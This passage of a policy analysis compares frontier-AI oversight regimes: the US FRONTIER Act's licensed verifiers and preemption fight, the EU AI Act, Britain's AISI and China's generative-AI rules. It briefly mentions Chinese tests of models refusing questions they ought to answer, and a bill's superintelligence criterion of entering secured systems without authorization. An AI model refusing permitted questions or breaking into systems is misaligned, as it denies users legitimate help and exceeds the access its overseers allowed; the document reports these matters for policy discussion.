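The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would have access to unredacted records and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

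Outside evaluators work against secrecy and exclusive control, as Leicht argues. They can also reduce an official's fear of blame for allowing a release, since she can point to their report. Under the bill, they also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Evaluators' incentives may undo some of this. The government would revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the fault and recommended a good enough remedy. The bill has no matching penalty for unnecessary alarm, so a nervous evaluator might report every conceivable fault. Developers choose their evaluators and would probably prefer lenient ones, but this opposite pressure won't necessarily cancel out the first.

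An agency could defeat the system by licensing only evaluators it expected to agree with it, or by ignoring their reports. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because reports given to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Publishing how often officials overrule the evaluators would make the system harder to defeat.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without such a power, an official who sees a serious but distant danger must either wait or exaggerate how close it is. Milder powers could therefore lead to less confinement, if officials used them instead of suspensions.

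### Europe, Britain and China

Other governments have tried some of these rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission and may contest the presumption. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, but it must give reasons, a legal basis and a deadline when it requests access. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

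Developers in Europe don't need approval before a release, so officials can't delay a model by failing to act. But officials may discover a danger only after people are using the model. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't limit how an intelligence service confines its own systems.

Britain relies on AISI, which tests models with their developers' consent. Companies may cooperate partly because sharing a model does not give the testers power over its release. But if a developer stopped cooperating, or another government cut off Britain's access, AISI would have no legal way to regain access.

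China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Technical guidance from 2024 calls for a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of another set that it ought to answer. The second test is unusual because it measures excessive caution. Its questions include some about China's political system, however, so its purpose isn't only usefulness. The rules mainly control what a service tells the Chinese public. They exempt research that companies don't offer to that public, and they haven't kept Chinese companies from publishing model weights for the rest of the world.

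| | Can the developer refuse government testing? | Must release wait? | Can officials stop a released model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Only if the company agrees | Not through AISI |
| China | No, for covered public services | Yes | Yes |
| United States, current framework | Officially, yes | Up to 30 days if the company takes part | Through other laws, such as export controls |

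Europe's arrangement limits official secrecy more than the others do, and Britain's delays releases the least. China requires officials' approval and still has many new models on the market, though its system was designed largely to control speech.

### American bills after the November elections

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The main dispute over the bill is now preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

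LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package might reach a floor vote in December. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

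The elections on 3 November changed its prospects. Democrats won both chambers and will take control of the committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

Trahan has already begun to rewrite her proposal. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version would let more protective state laws survive, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November that is described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version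 would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

The technology industry wants a single national standard. Its trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is a rare attempt to quantify lost benefits, but it rests on the association's own assumptions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

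Other proposals would confine AI more tightly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to enter secured computer systems without authorization, which some existing models arguably have. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, which would move some of the work back to a civilian agency.

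More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to look into AI failures as they happen. The caucus resembles the investigator Leicht wants, but caucuses have no power to demand evidence, so it would depend on its members' contacts.

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, enough to pass a bill there without Republican votes. Their 56 Senate seats will leave them four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate. They will also be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and the White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A version that Obernolte rejects could therefore pass the House easily and still fail in the Senate or be vetoed.
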